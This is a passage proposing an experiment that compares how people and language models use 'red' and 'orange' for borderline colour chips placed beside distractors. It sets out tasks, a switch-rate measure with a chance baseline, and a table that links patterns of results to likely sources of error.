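Models can therefore use earlier conversation, but they may succeed by remembering names. A test of how they interpret "orange" beside a new distractor should use chips they have not seen before and start a new conversation for each trial.

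### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. It uses about 100 chips from the zone where people waver between "red" and "orange". Each has a redder partner and a yellower partner, both about 15 units away by the corrected colour-difference formula, so that people can easily see the difference but both words remain plausible. Speakers may use only "orange" or "red", and listeners know this. People and models do the same five tasks:

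1. Name each chip alone, several times.
2. Say which of two chips is redder.
3. Name each borderline chip beside its redder partner and, in a separate trial, beside its yellower partner.
4. As a listener, choose between the same two chips on hearing "orange" and, in a separate trial, on hearing "red".
5. As a listener, choose in displays where the distractor fits the word better but has a better name, and in the matching controls.

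The experimenter shuffles the positions of the chips and the order of the answers, and shows the chips both in one image and in separate images. People should complete enough other trials between the two displays of a chip that they are unlikely to remember its earlier name. The models then repeat the tasks with each chip's CIELAB coordinates in place of the image. In the naming tasks with two chips, the experimenter asks only for a name in half of the prompts, and explains in the other half that a partner has to find the chip.

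The main measure is the switch rate, the share of borderline chips whose name changes in the predicted direction:

switch rate = (chips called "orange" beside the redder partner and "red" beside the yellower one) / (all borderline chips).

Some chips will switch names by chance. A speaker who ignores the distractors and says "orange" half the time will produce the predicted pair of names for 25% of the chips, and the opposite pair equally often. To estimate this baseline, the experimenter shows each display twice, measures how often the name changes, and halves the result, since only half of the chance changes go in the predicted direction. If the model always gives the same answer to identical prompts, the repeated trials should differ in some irrelevant way, such as the positions of the chips.

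For comparison, the RSA speaker in the first worked example would have a switch rate of 49% with a rationality of 1 and about 94% with a rationality of 4. A model should be judged against the human rate, which is unknown, not against 100%.

The next table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Pattern of results | Likely source of the errors |
|---|---|
| The model can't say which chip is redder, but does well with coordinates | Perception |
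| It orders the chips correctly, but places the border between "red" and "orange" differently from people | Vocabulary |
| It names single chips as people do, but its switch rate is no higher than its baseline and it often picks the worse-fitting chip as a listener | Comparison |
| It does well on all of these tasks, but picks the better-fitting chip in both the special displays and their controls | Reasoning about the speaker |
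| Its answers change with the positions, the order of the answers or the number of images | Format of the test |

A model with an unusual vocabulary could appear to ignore the distractors, because chips that are borderline for people might all be plainly orange for the model. The experimenter should therefore also calculate the switch rate for chips that the model itself names inconsistently in the first task. If the model switches names for those chips, it can compare colours, and its border between orange and red is just in a different place from people's.

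If the model succeeds on the version with coordinates, that would show it can choose the right word when it doesn't have to extract the colours from an image. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not know which coordinates people call "orange". To rule this out, the experimenter could replace the coordinates with the applicabilities, for example by stating that "orange" fits the first chip 0.6 and the second 0.7. If the model still fails the special displays, it has trouble with the reasoning, since it no longer needs to see or name any colour.

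A model might also choose the right chip as a listener but, as a speaker, give a chip the same name beside either partner. If it starts to change the name once the prompt mentions a partner, it can make the comparison but doesn't do so unprompted, much like GPT-5.5 with its long descriptions of baskets. If it still doesn't change the name, the difficulty is specific to producing words.

A human comparison matters most for the special displays. In the games with shapes and creatures, roughly a third of people behaved like literal listeners, so many people may also pick the vivid reddish orange when they hear "orange". A model that did the same would differ from an ideal pragmatic listener but might still behave like an ordinary human player.
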